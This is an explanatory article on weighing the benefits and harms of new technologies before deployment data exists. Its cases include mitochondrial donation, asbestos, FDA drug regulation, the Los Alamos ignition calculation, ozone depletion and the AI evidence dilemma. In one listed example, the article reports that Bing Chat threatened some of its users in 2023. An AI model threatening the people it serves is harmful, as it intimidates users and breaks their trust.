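# Weighing the benefits and harms of new technologies before there is data from their use

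## What does it mean to judge a technology before it is in use?

Governments, regulators and companies often have to decide whether to permit, fund or restrict a technology before anyone uses it in ordinary life. At that stage they have no deployment data, meaning observations of the technology's effects in ordinary use by its real users. They may have a lot of other evidence, since a drug, a reactor design or an artificial intelligence (AI) system can pass hundreds of tests before release, but they still have to infer both the benefits and the harms from those tests. Work on this problem goes under several names, including risk analysis, decision theory and technology assessment, and much of it is older than the current argument about AI.

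### The 2015 vote on mitochondrial donation

On 3 February 2015 the UK House of Commons voted on whether to legalise mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment. Mitochondria produce much of a cell's energy. They contain a little of their own DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, and mutations in it can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In one version of the treatment, pronuclear transfer, doctors remove the nuclear DNA from a donor's fertilised egg and replace it with the nuclear DNA from the mother's fertilised egg. The child then has its parents' nuclear DNA and mostly the donor's mitochondria.

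A panel of scientists had by then reviewed the evidence three times for the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the UK fertility regulator. The last review before the vote, the HFEA's *Third Scientific Review of the Safety and Efficacy of Methods to Avoid Mitochondrial Disease* (2014), covered mouse experiments going back to the 1980s, four healthy macaques that had reached the age of five after a closely related procedure, and laboratory work on human eggs and embryos. A group at Newcastle University had found that less than 2% of the mother's mitochondrial DNA carried over when they used pronuclear transfer on human eggs. The panel saw nothing to suggest that the techniques were unsafe, but it listed experiments that researchers still had to finish and warned that research could not guarantee safety the first time a clinic used a treatment. In *Controversial GM babies plan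 'not unsafe', say scientists*, The Christian Institute, a campaign group, quoted the panel's chair, Andy Greenfield, on safety in humans: "We won't know that until it's actually done in humans".

Opponents also had to infer what would happen. In the debate recorded in Hansard (2015), the official record of Parliament, the Labour MP Robert Flello objected that the safety tests were incomplete. He also cited an attempt in China more than a decade earlier, in which a triplet pregnancy ended without a live birth. The health minister, Jane Ellison, replied that the panel had considered that case. Flello was drawing conclusions about future pregnancies in Newcastle from one pregnancy in China, much as Ellison was drawing conclusions about children from macaques and embryos. The benefits were also an estimate. The Newcastle group calculated that the procedure could help 2,473 women in the UK, equivalent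 to 152 births a year, according to *UK parliament gives three-parent IVF the go-ahead* (New Scientist, 2015).

MPs approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 (UK Parliament, *Commons debate statutory instrument on mitochondrial donation*, 2015). Ten years later, Newcastle Hospitals reported eight births from 22 patients in *Eight babies born after mitochondrial donation treatment*. All the babies were healthy at birth, though the doctors want to follow them for longer. The safety forecast has held up so far, but births have been far below 152 a year. That figure counted women who could in principle benefit, whereas the regulator allows the procedure only for women whom embryo testing is unlikely to help. The good results do not prove that the 128 MPs who voted against the regulations reasoned badly, because nobody had those results in 2015.

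### Kinds of evidence before deployment

Theoretical reasoning infers a technology's effects from known laws, mechanisms or models without observing those effects. Empirical reasoning infers them from observations, either of the technology itself or of similar cases. Between a pure deduction and a full record of deployment there is a ladder of evidence, and most disputes about new technologies draw on several rungs at once:

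- Deduction from established laws. Only mothers pass on mitochondrial DNA, so a boy born after the treatment cannot pass a leftover mutation to his own children.
- Mechanistic models, which derive an effect from how the parts of a system interact. The number of mitochondria per cell drops very low early in development, so a small share of faulty DNA in an embryo could by chance become a large share in some tissues.
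- Analogy and base rates. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to the new one. Engineers estimate how often a familiar component will fail from long records of its use.
- Laboratory tests. Before airbags became common around 1990, safety engineers staged crashes with dummies of many sizes, including some that represented infants and pregnant women.
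- Pilots and trials. Newcastle offers pronuclear transfer within a research study and follows the children's development.
- Expert judgement. The HFEA panel read the literature, questioned researchers and gave an overall opinion.
- Scenarios, which describe several possible futures without necessarily saying which is likeliest. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, present four for AI up to 2030, running from stagnation to faster progress.

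The order is only rough. Expert judgement and scenarios draw on all the other kinds of evidence, and a panel's opinion adds little if that evidence is poor. Evidence from closer to real use is not always better, since a sound deduction can be worth more than a small, badly run trial.

"Theoretical" and "empirical" are best understood as the two ends of this range, because almost every real argument mixes them. The rule that only mothers pass on mitochondrial DNA came from observation, and applying a laboratory result to a real setting requires some theory. For example, applying the Newcastle measurement of less than 2% to children requires assuming that the mother's share stays roughly the same as an embryo grows. In five of the eight children the harmful mutation was undetectable, but in the other three it ranged from 5% to 16% in blood and from 9% to 20% in urine. Progress Educational Trust,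 in *Mitochondrial donation a triumph of scientific innovation and so much more*, read the highest figure as a hint of some reversion to the mother's type. The laboratory measurement may have been accurate, but the assumption was too simple. In discussing the limits of embryo testing, the HFEA panel had already described how such a rise could happen.

Judging a technology still depends partly on theory once there are patients. The Newcastle doctors regard these levels as harmless because symptoms of these mutations appear only above about 80%. Three of the eight children had early health problems, including one with an abnormal heart rhythm. The doctors doubt that the procedure was responsible, partly because they assume it would affect all the children in a similar way, which is reasonable with a group of eight.

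Airbags show the same gap in an ordinary product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007, revised 2022) recounts that airbags caused a considerable number of injuries, mostly minor, despite all the tests with dummies, and that engineers reduced these injuries by studying real accidents. The dummy tests could be only as realistic as the engineers' ideas about passengers and crashes.

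### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Two forecasts can rest on equally good tests and still differ in how well anyone can quantify them. The standard distinction, credited to the 1921 book *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* by the economist Frank Knight, is between risk and uncertainty. *Risk, uncertainty and prophet* (Rakow, 2010) summarizes it as the difference between decisions where the probabilities are known and decisions where nobody can measure them. Decision theorists now also use "uncertainty" for a probability that is only partly known, for example one known to lie between 0.1 and 0.4.

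Under risk, an analyst can multiply the probability of a harm by its severity to get an expected loss. If an accident would kill 1,000 people and has a 1% chance of happening, the expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 deaths, and a technology that would save 20 lives looks worth having on that measure. But if the analyst knows only that the chance is between 0.1% and 10%, the expected loss is anywhere from 1 death to 100, and the calculation no longer settles whether to go ahead.

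Strictly speaking, probabilities are known only for things like fair coins and dice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes almost every real decision as one made under uncertainty, and "risk", where the probabilities are treated as known, as a simplification people choose. This simplification does little harm for a component with decades of failure records, but it can hide most of what is in doubt about a new type of component, whose failure rate is an expert's estimate.

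Under deep uncertainty, the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. Using a wider range of probabilities does not help with an outcome that nobody has thought of. Hansson (2018), in *Risk Analysis under Structural Uncertainty*, points out that standard decision theory assumes a well-defined decision with known options and potential consequences, but that people have to make many real decisions, particularly about safety, without much of that information.

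### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that society can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if it knows about them and can still change the technology. The Collingridge dilemma is that society seldom meets both conditions at once. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but too little is known about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

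Collingridge's own example of the dilemma was the car. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that in 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the problems with air pollution or leaded petrol. Later everyone could see those problems, but change was hard. People learn about many of a technology's effects late because they appear only after it is deployed and scaled up, as the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* also points out. By then the technology is harder to change because other technologies have come to depend on it and would have to change too. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

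He thought that reliable prediction at the early stage was impossible, and advised people to prefer decisions they could correct. With such decisions, people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and undo the damage at small cost. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he looked for: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle. Where nobody knows what a correction would cost, he favoured options with low fixed costs, since these leave less money sunk in a mistake.

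Croy's main objection is that this advice still requires prediction. Flexibility costs money, and to decide how much of it to buy, a developer needs some idea of how frequent and serious the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Collingridge answered that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. That seems right for ranking the options, since a plant that takes ten years to build will clearly be harder to correct than one that takes ten months. But Croy's objection still holds for deciding how much more to pay for the quicker plant, because the ranking can't settle that.

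Croy also doubts that the choice is ever so stark, because foresight comes in degrees. Someone assessing the electric car in 1990 could draw on decades of experience with cars, and so could predict its effects far better than someone assessing the petrol car in 1908. The dilemma is therefore most severe for technologies without close precedents.

A decision that a regulator can correct can still be permanent for the people it affects. The HFEA approves mitochondrial donation one patient at a time, so it could stop the programme if the children began to fall ill. But a family cannot undo the treatment once a child is born, and a girl born after it will pass her mitochondria on to any children she has.

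### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

A related argument is now prominent in AI policy. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, governments backed a regular scientific review of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The review's first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers will often have to weigh the benefits and risks of coming advances without much scientific evidence. Measures taken early on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, and a sudden leap in capabilities could make it too late to reduce the harm.

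The 2026 edition keeps the dilemma and states the risks of acting early more strongly. Bengio and colleagues warn that premature measures could be harmful as well as ineffective, and that bad ones could become entrenched, as Collingridge worried technologies would.

Another difference between the two dilemmas is that Collingridge had in mind a single technology that moves from an early, flexible stage to a late, rigid one. General-purpose AI is already in wide use, but the deployment data describe existing systems, and new ones arrive faster than researchers can study the old. Bengio and colleagues therefore find the evidence uneven. They consider it robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity, but for risks that depend on future capabilities it consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis, all of which rank below deployment data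 as evidence.

Companies have already had to act on such evidence. In 2025, several AI developers' tests did not show that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, but could not rule it out, so the developers released the models with additional safeguards. How far governments should go on similar evidence remains politically disputed.

### False alarms and missed harms

Anyone who decides on a technology before there is data from its use risks either a false alarm, which is acting against a harm that would not have occurred, or a missed harm, which is failing to act against one that then occurs.

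| | The harm would have occurred | The harm would not have occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Society acts against it | Protection, if the measure works | False alarm |
| Society does not act | Missed harm | No harm, and no cost of protection |

Statisticians call the same pair type I errors, or false positives, and type II errors, or false negatives. Scientists usually take more care to avoid false positives, because they do not want textbooks to report effects that do not exist. Practical decisions can call for the opposite. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an airline is unsure whether an engine has a serious defect. It is better to delay the flight and find that the engine is sound than to take off with a faulty one. The choice is harder with a new chemical or medical treatment, because a false alarm may have far worse consequences than a delayed flight.

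For a given body of evidence, guarding more strictly against either missed harms or false alarms makes the other more likely. Better evidence can reduce both errors, and either does less damage if the decision can be corrected, which is also part of the case for sometimes waiting. But missed harms are easier to learn from, because they usually leave victims whom someone can count. If the Commons had rejected mitochondrial donation in 2015, the eight children in Newcastle would not exist, and it would have been very hard to show afterwards that the vote had been a false alarm.

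## Is there better evidence for benefits or for harms at the start?

Before a technology is in wide use, there is usually better evidence for its intended benefit than for its harms. Developers design a product to produce that benefit, and they run and pay for tests of whether it does. Harms are mostly unintended, so few people design tests for them. But some of the largest benefits of past technologies were also unintended, and at the start there was no evidence for them. Early evidence is therefore better for intended effects than for unintended ones, which can make a technology look either better or worse than it will turn out to be.

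### Why tests find benefits more easily

Drug trials are among the most careful tests that any product undergoes before sale, but even they are better at finding benefits than harms. A trial's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect that exists. In *Hollow Hunt for Harms*, Stegenga (2016) argues that trial designers increase the power to detect benefits at the expense of the power to detect harms.

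Trials can be too small to reveal rare harms. Suppose that a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000, and that 3,000 people take it in trials. The probability that it causes liver failure in at least one of them is 1 − 0.9999^3,000, or about 26%. If 5 million people take the drug after approval, it will cause liver failure in about 500. Trials can also be too short. Some antidepressant trials lasted only weeks, whereas the stunted growth that methylphenidate (Ritalin) can cause in children shows up about three years into treatment.

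Trial designers also tend to exclude people who are elderly, have other illnesses or take other drugs. This protects people at higher risk and makes the results less variable, so a benefit is easier to detect, but it removes the patients the drug is most likely to harm. GlaxoSmithKline funded a large trial, RECORD, in response to evidence that its diabetes drug rosiglitazone caused heart disease. The trial had 16 exclusion criteria, and its participants had a heart attack rate about 40% below that of similar patients in the general population.

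Stegenga cites a group that recalculated the power of several trials that had reported no statistically significant serious harms. Their power to detect such harms ranged from 0.07 to 0.37, so even the trial with the most power was more likely to miss a real harm than detect it. He blames design choices and thinks larger, longer randomised trials could detect harms reliably.

Outside drug research, many investigators hardly look for harms. *Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials* reports that only 12 of 249 trials of exercise for chronic low back pain measured adverse events systematically. It also notes that drug trials can overestimate harms. Reviews that pool many trials seldom supply the missing evidence on harms, because most focus on potential benefits (Qureshi, Mayo-Wilson and Li, 2021, *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper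 1*).

### Asbestos, 1879 to 1999

Asbestos, a fibrous mineral that resists heat, had benefits that anyone could see at once. Boiler insulation saves fuel from the day someone fits it. In 1919 one writer claimed that asbestos could have prevented 95% of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires during the 1870s and 1880s. The diseases it causes appear 10 to 40 years after exposure. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, trace what happened:

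| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1879 | Mining of white asbestos begins at Thetford, Canada |
| 1898 | Lucy Deane, a UK factory inspector, reports lung injuries among asbestos workers |
| 1906 | A French inspector reports about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work |
| 1918 | By now, US and Canadian insurers are refusing to cover asbestos workers |
| 1930 | A UK government study finds asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of workers with 20 or more years' employment |
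| 1931 | The UK introduces the world's first rules on asbestos dust |
| 1955 | The epidemiologist Richard Doll finds ten times the expected lung cancer risk among long-exposed workers in Rochdale |
| 1960 | Researchers in South Africa link asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen |
| 1997–99 | France, the UK and the EU ban all forms of asbestos, with EU members given until 2005 to comply |

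The first warning about asbestos came 19 years after mining began, and the bans came about a century after that. Part of the reason for the delay was what Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". Factories gradually became less dusty, so the people who were ill at any given time had worked in earlier, dustier conditions, while those working in the new conditions had not yet had time to fall ill. A company could always say that current exposures were safe, and nobody could show otherwise for another 20 to 40 years. A doctor made roughly this argument to a UK government inquiry in 1906, and others repeated it for decades.

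The harm from asbestos was hard to see for other reasons too. Asbestos alone raised the risk of lung cancer about 5-fold and smoking alone about 10-fold, but the two together raised it more than 50-fold. As smoking spread, it became harder to tell which lung cancers asbestos had caused. Some victims had never worked with the material. In a London study of 76 mesothelioma cases, just over half of the patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the rest had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory. Workers also pointed to the healthy pensioners at the factory's annual party, but that group left out anyone who had already died.

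Delay explains only some of this history, because officials also failed to investigate. The doctor who gave evidence in 1906 had treated a man who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Nobody checked his claim, although a survey of the factory's workers was possible at the time.

### Benefits that nobody foresaw

Anyone can describe a plausible way for a technology to go wrong before it is built, but showing that it does some good takes a working product. Hopeful scenarios are just as easy to write, though they can't include uses that nobody has thought of yet. A new technology can therefore have a long list of possible harms and only one or two well-understood benefits.

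Rosenberg recounts in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, for example, that patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the US telephone company, at first refused to apply for a patent on the laser. Charles Townes, who later won a Nobel Prize for his laser research, said the lawyers explained that "optical waves had never been of any importance to communications". In 1966 the best transatlantic telephone cable could carry 138 conversations at once. By the early 1990s, cables that combined lasers with optical fibre could carry nearly 1.5 million.

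The lawyers' mistake was understandable, because the laser was of little use to a telephone company without good optical fibre. Rosenberg argues that an invention's value often depends on other inventions and on years of improvement. The first electronic digital computer, for example, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a room more than 100 feet long, and people who expected the world to need only a few computers may have been right about computers of that kind.

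Rosenberg calls his evidence anecdotal, and he deliberately chose many of the century's most important innovations. His cases show that people can miss enormous benefits, but not how often they do. He also says that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail, so it would be a mistake to assume that every new technology has a large unforeseen benefit.

In a chapter of Pritchard (2001), *Capturing the Unexpected Benefits of Medical Research*, Annetine Gelijns and Alan Moskowitz found that by 1995, 40% of the revenue from the 20 best-selling US drugs of 1993 came from secondary uses. The share for drugs in general is probably lower, since drugs with several uses are more likely to become best-sellers. The figure also measures revenue rather than health. The book's publisher receives an annual grant from the British drug industry.

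Some benefits of drugs were found only after doctors had begun using them for something else. Doctors first used alpha-blockers for high blood pressure, and it took another 20 years to establish that they also relieve the symptoms of an enlarged prostate. Minoxidil, another blood pressure drug, caused uncontrolled hair growth as a side effect, which led to its later use as a treatment for baldness.

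Such benefits may also lack a sponsor. Von Hippel, DeMonaco and de Jong explain in *Market failure in the diffusion of clinician-developed innovations* that doctors who discover a new use for an existing drug often have little incentive to spread the news beyond their own patients. In these cases nobody has much reason to pay for a trial of the benefit.

### The drug regulator's two errors

A drug regulator misses a harm when it approves a dangerous drug, and raises a false alarm when it blocks or delays a useful one. Around 1960, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept the sedative thalidomide off the market because it had been inadequately tested. The drug caused severe deformities in babies, and her decision spared the US most of that harm. About 20,000 Americans still received it as an experimental drug, and ten women who had taken it in early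 pregnancy gave birth to deformed babies. In 1962 Congress amended the drug law to make companies prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also ended the rule that a drug could go on sale unless the FDA rejected it within 60 days.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much these amendments had reduced the number of new drugs. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, describes his method. He fitted a model in which the number of new drugs followed demand with a lag, using data from 1948 to 1962. He then used the model to forecast how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments. The actual number was far lower. Grabowski and colleagues counted 233 new chemical entities (compounds not previously marketed) introduced in 1957–61 but only 76 in 1967–71. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the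 amendments.

To estimate the benefit, Peltzman compared demand for new drugs shortly after launch with demand four years later. If exaggerated claims had misled doctors, demand should have fallen as doctors learned the truth. It hardly fell, so he concluded that patients had wasted little money on useless drugs before 1962. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Peltzman estimated that consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but lost $300–400 million from the reduced flow of drugs and information and about $50 million from weaker competition. He put the net loss at $250–350 million a year. He also suggested, more tentatively, that society should accept a higher chance of another thalidomide in return for faster medical advances.

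Peltzman's weakest step is attributing the whole shortfall to the amendments. Grabowski and colleagues list other possible causes. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s, thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious, and advances in toxicology might have led companies to test more regardless of the law. Peltzman's model included none of these, so his estimate of regulation's effect probably includes some of theirs.

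Peltzman's finding of little waste is also open to doubt. Expert panels later reviewed the drugs that had reached the market between 1938 and 1962 and judged only 12% effective for all their claims, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. Peltzman cited expert ratings in which fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective. The two results don't directly conflict, because a drug can fail one of its claims and still be useful. But the panels' findings suggest that steady demand from doctors was a poor test of whether the claims were true.

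FDA officials also objected that nobody could put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. At a Senate hearing in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman replied that he was not a pharmacologist, and that his estimate depended as much on drugs that companies had never developed. Nelson told him that his whole case collapsed without such proof, but no estimate of undeveloped drugs could provide it, because nobody can name those drugs or the patients who would have taken them.

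The pharmacologist William Wardell had more success. He compared the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971, and argued that Britain had gained more from earlier access than it had lost from side effects. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and in 1974 the head of its drugs bureau withdrew the agency's earlier denials of a lag. By then there was fairly good evidence that some delays had been harmful, though Peltzman's dollar figures remained doubtful.

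Politicians had little reason to look for such delays. The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said that Congress had held too many hearings criticising drug approvals to count, but that he could not find one that had investigated a failure to approve a drug. The people harmed by delay are easier to count in an epidemic, when officials publish the number of deaths every day. *Peltzman Revisited*, a recent economic analysis, estimates that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

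### Who produces the evidence

Money and professional interests also affect which effects anyone studies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that governments should not hold AI regulation to too high a standard of evidence, partly because the existing evidence is biased, and that they should start with rules that produce more of it. They list several biases:

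- Selective disclosure. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, as of early 2025, had published no report on what had caused it.
- Ease of measurement. Developers can easily find openly offensive statements about a social group and train a model not to make them, but subtler biases in how it describes people remain.
- Lack of precedent. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.
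- Industry funding. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023, and most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money.

They add that AI researchers are an unrepresentative group, and that influential papers in the field emphasise performance far more than users' rights.

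The precedent of nine successful Challenger flights was weak evidence of safety. Even if each flight had a 10% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen 39% of the time (0.9^9). Casper and colleagues worry mainly that these biases hide harms. The biases in disclosure and funding probably do, since companies gain from looking safe. But benefits can also be hard to measure or lack a precedent, as the laser's use in telephone cables did.

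Similar selection probably affects people who study risks, though Casper and colleagues do not raise the question. Someone who thinks a technology is harmless has little reason to spend a career on its dangers, and an investigation that finds nothing wrong attracts less attention. A congressional aide told Seidman that there was "no sense in having hearings unless you are going to get coverage". Estimates of harm can also have sponsors with a stake in the result. Gee and Greenberg cite a calculation, from a study for Greenpeace, that a Dutch asbestos ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared some 34,000 victims.

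But the two groups differ in what they can hide. Drug companies often control the results of their own trials, while a campaign group usually has to work with data that others hold. When an asbestos manufacturer refused the US researcher Irving Selikoff access to its records, he used a trade union's instead. He found asbestosis in 339 of 392 workers with at least 20 years' exposure. The finding was sound, although the union had an interest in the answer. So was Doll's 1955 study, which an asbestos company had asked for and the company's directors tried to suppress. A sponsor's interest is a good reason to ask what the sponsor could have withheld, but it doesn't show that a finding is wrong.

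### Which features tilt the evidence

Many technologies have features from both halves of this table. A new drug may have a rare side effect that its trials missed and a second use that nobody has thought of.

| Feature of the technology | Early evidence is stronger for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The intended effect is quick and easy to measure | Benefits | Asbestos insulation |
| Harm appears years after exposure | Benefits | Mesothelioma |
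| Harm is rare, or affects people whom tests exclude | Benefits | Heart attacks in rosiglitazone patients |
| Harm depends on a second exposure | Benefits | Asbestos and smoking |
| Harm falls on non-users | Benefits | Neighbours of asbestos factories |
| The developer pays for the tests and controls the results | Benefits | Company-funded drug trials |
| Harm is dramatic and easy to trace to its cause | Harms | Thalidomide |
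| The main uses depend on later inventions | Harms | The laser and optical fibre |
| Nobody profits from proving a new use | Harms | New uses that doctors find for old drugs |
| Nobody can identify the people who lose from delay | Harms | Patients who needed drugs that companies never developed |

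## When can theory alone be trusted?

Tests tend to miss effects that are rare, slow or unforeseen, so people who judge a new technology often have to rely on theory. Theory is sometimes enough. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, points out that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without seeing one explode. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945 without having tested that design.

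This example is favourable to theory, though. Physicists had already measured how much energy a uranium nucleus releases when it splits, and they only needed to predict that the harm would be very large. Forecasts about AI can't draw on any theory as well established as nuclear physics, and Bommasani and colleagues themselves call the scientific foundations of modern AI immature. Theory has a mixed record even in nuclear physics, where scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory got one important prediction right and another badly wrong within eight years.

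### Two predictions from Los Alamos

Some of the physicists developing the atomic bomb for the United States worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough for its nuclei to react too, the reaction could spread around the world. Theorists had convinced themselves before the first test, in July 1945, that this would not happen. In August 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report, LA-602.

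They compared the rate at which very hot air gains energy from nuclear reactions with the rate at which it loses energy through radiation, which its fast-moving electrons give off as they pass close to nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without reheating the air. The burning can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it.

The physicists could calculate the energy losses fairly well, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other. They therefore chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that the nuclei reacted practically every time they touched, that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, near the top of the possible range, and that all this energy stayed in the air where the reaction took place. Even under these assumptions, the energy losses exceeded the gains.

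At around 100 billion degrees, the margin fell to less than a factor of three. But only a bomb far bigger than any then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. In such a large fireball, the electrons would also lose energy to light, and the reaction would stop. The three physicists still thought further work was highly desirable, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979, physicists at the Livermore laboratory repeated the analysis in more detail and found that no explosion could ignite the Earth's air or oceans.

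The other prediction was for Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists expected an explosion equivalent to 6 or 7 million tons of TNT, but got 15 million. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, US servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Only 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and the designers assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would add little to the explosion. Instead, neutrons from the explosion turned lithium-7 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very easily.

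The designers of Castle Bravo had far more experience of nuclear explosions in 1954 than Konopinski and his colleagues had in 1946, but their question was harder. Konopinski's group could show that the atmosphere was safe by finding an upper limit on the energy gained, so they could replace each unknown quantity with a pessimistic guess. The Bravo designers needed to predict the yield itself, and they were wrong by more than a factor of two because they left out a single reaction. An upper limit can also fail if it omits a large enough source of energy, but the 1946 calculation already assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted at nearly every collision, which left less room for an omission to matter.

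### The ozone layer

A theory can also be right about the cause of a harm and wrong about its size. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. Nobody had observed any damage. Their argument had four steps:

1. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere and do not dissolve in rain, so they build up there. The British scientist James Lovelock had already found one of them in air over the Atlantic, far from any factory.
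2. The gases slowly drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The product then meets a free oxygen atom, which sets the chlorine free again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

Because the fourth step releases the chlorine, one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Chemists could study the reactions in a laboratory and estimate how much CFC industry was releasing. By the early 1980s most models forecast that the world would lose a few per cent of its ozone over many decades.

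In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had already fallen by more than a third. The models had included only reactions between gases. Most of the chlorine in the lower stratosphere is normally held in two compounds that do not destroy ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. But in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, thin clouds form in the stratosphere, and the two compounds react with each other on the surface of the cloud particles, releasing chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone quickly.

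Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs would destroy ozone, and each of the four steps in their argument was sound. But forecasting how much ozone would be lost, and where, also required a complete list of chlorine's other possible reactions, and some were missing. The missing reactions made the harm worse, but nobody could have known from the steps chemists had already checked whether they would increase or reduce it.

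### Drugs for irregular heartbeats

Heart attack survivors whose hearts often produced extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors in the 1980s had a plausible theory that these drugs would prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in June 1987, was designed to find out. It enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour but mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried up to three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, and went on to the main trial only if one of them suppressed the extra beats. Of the 2,309 patients recruited by March 1989, 1,727 went on to the main trial. The investigators randomly assigned these patients an active drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. The investigators had planned for 4,400 patients, according to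 Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

In April 1989 the CAST investigators stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide. After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients on either drug had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The *Preliminary report* (1989) put the risk of death on the drugs at 2.5 times the risk on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The investigators kept testing moricizine until August 1991, when excess deaths led them to stop that part of the trial also.

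The theory was that the drugs would reduce extra heartbeats and that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. The first step held for every patient in the main trial because the investigators had excluded everyone for whom it failed. The second step rested on a correlation. Extra beats may have been only a sign of a damaged heart, in which case removing them would not repair the damage. The drugs evidently also did some harm of their own, though the investigators could not say how they caused the deaths.

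Chemists could study chlorine's reactions with ozone one at a time, but researchers could check the link between extra heartbeats and death only by giving the drugs to many patients and counting the deaths. The trial could easily have missed the harm if it had been smaller or had measured only heartbeats, because the drugs did reduce the extra beats.

### The Space Shuttle

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the presidential commission on the 1986 Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's working engineers put the risk of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

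After Challenger, NASA lost Columbia in 2003. By July 2005 it had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights, or 1 in 57, according to The New York Times (2005). The probability of losing at least two in that many flights is about 31% using the engineers' estimate and about 1 in 1.6 million using the managers'. Bad luck therefore can't reasonably explain the gap between the managers' estimate and the actual losses.

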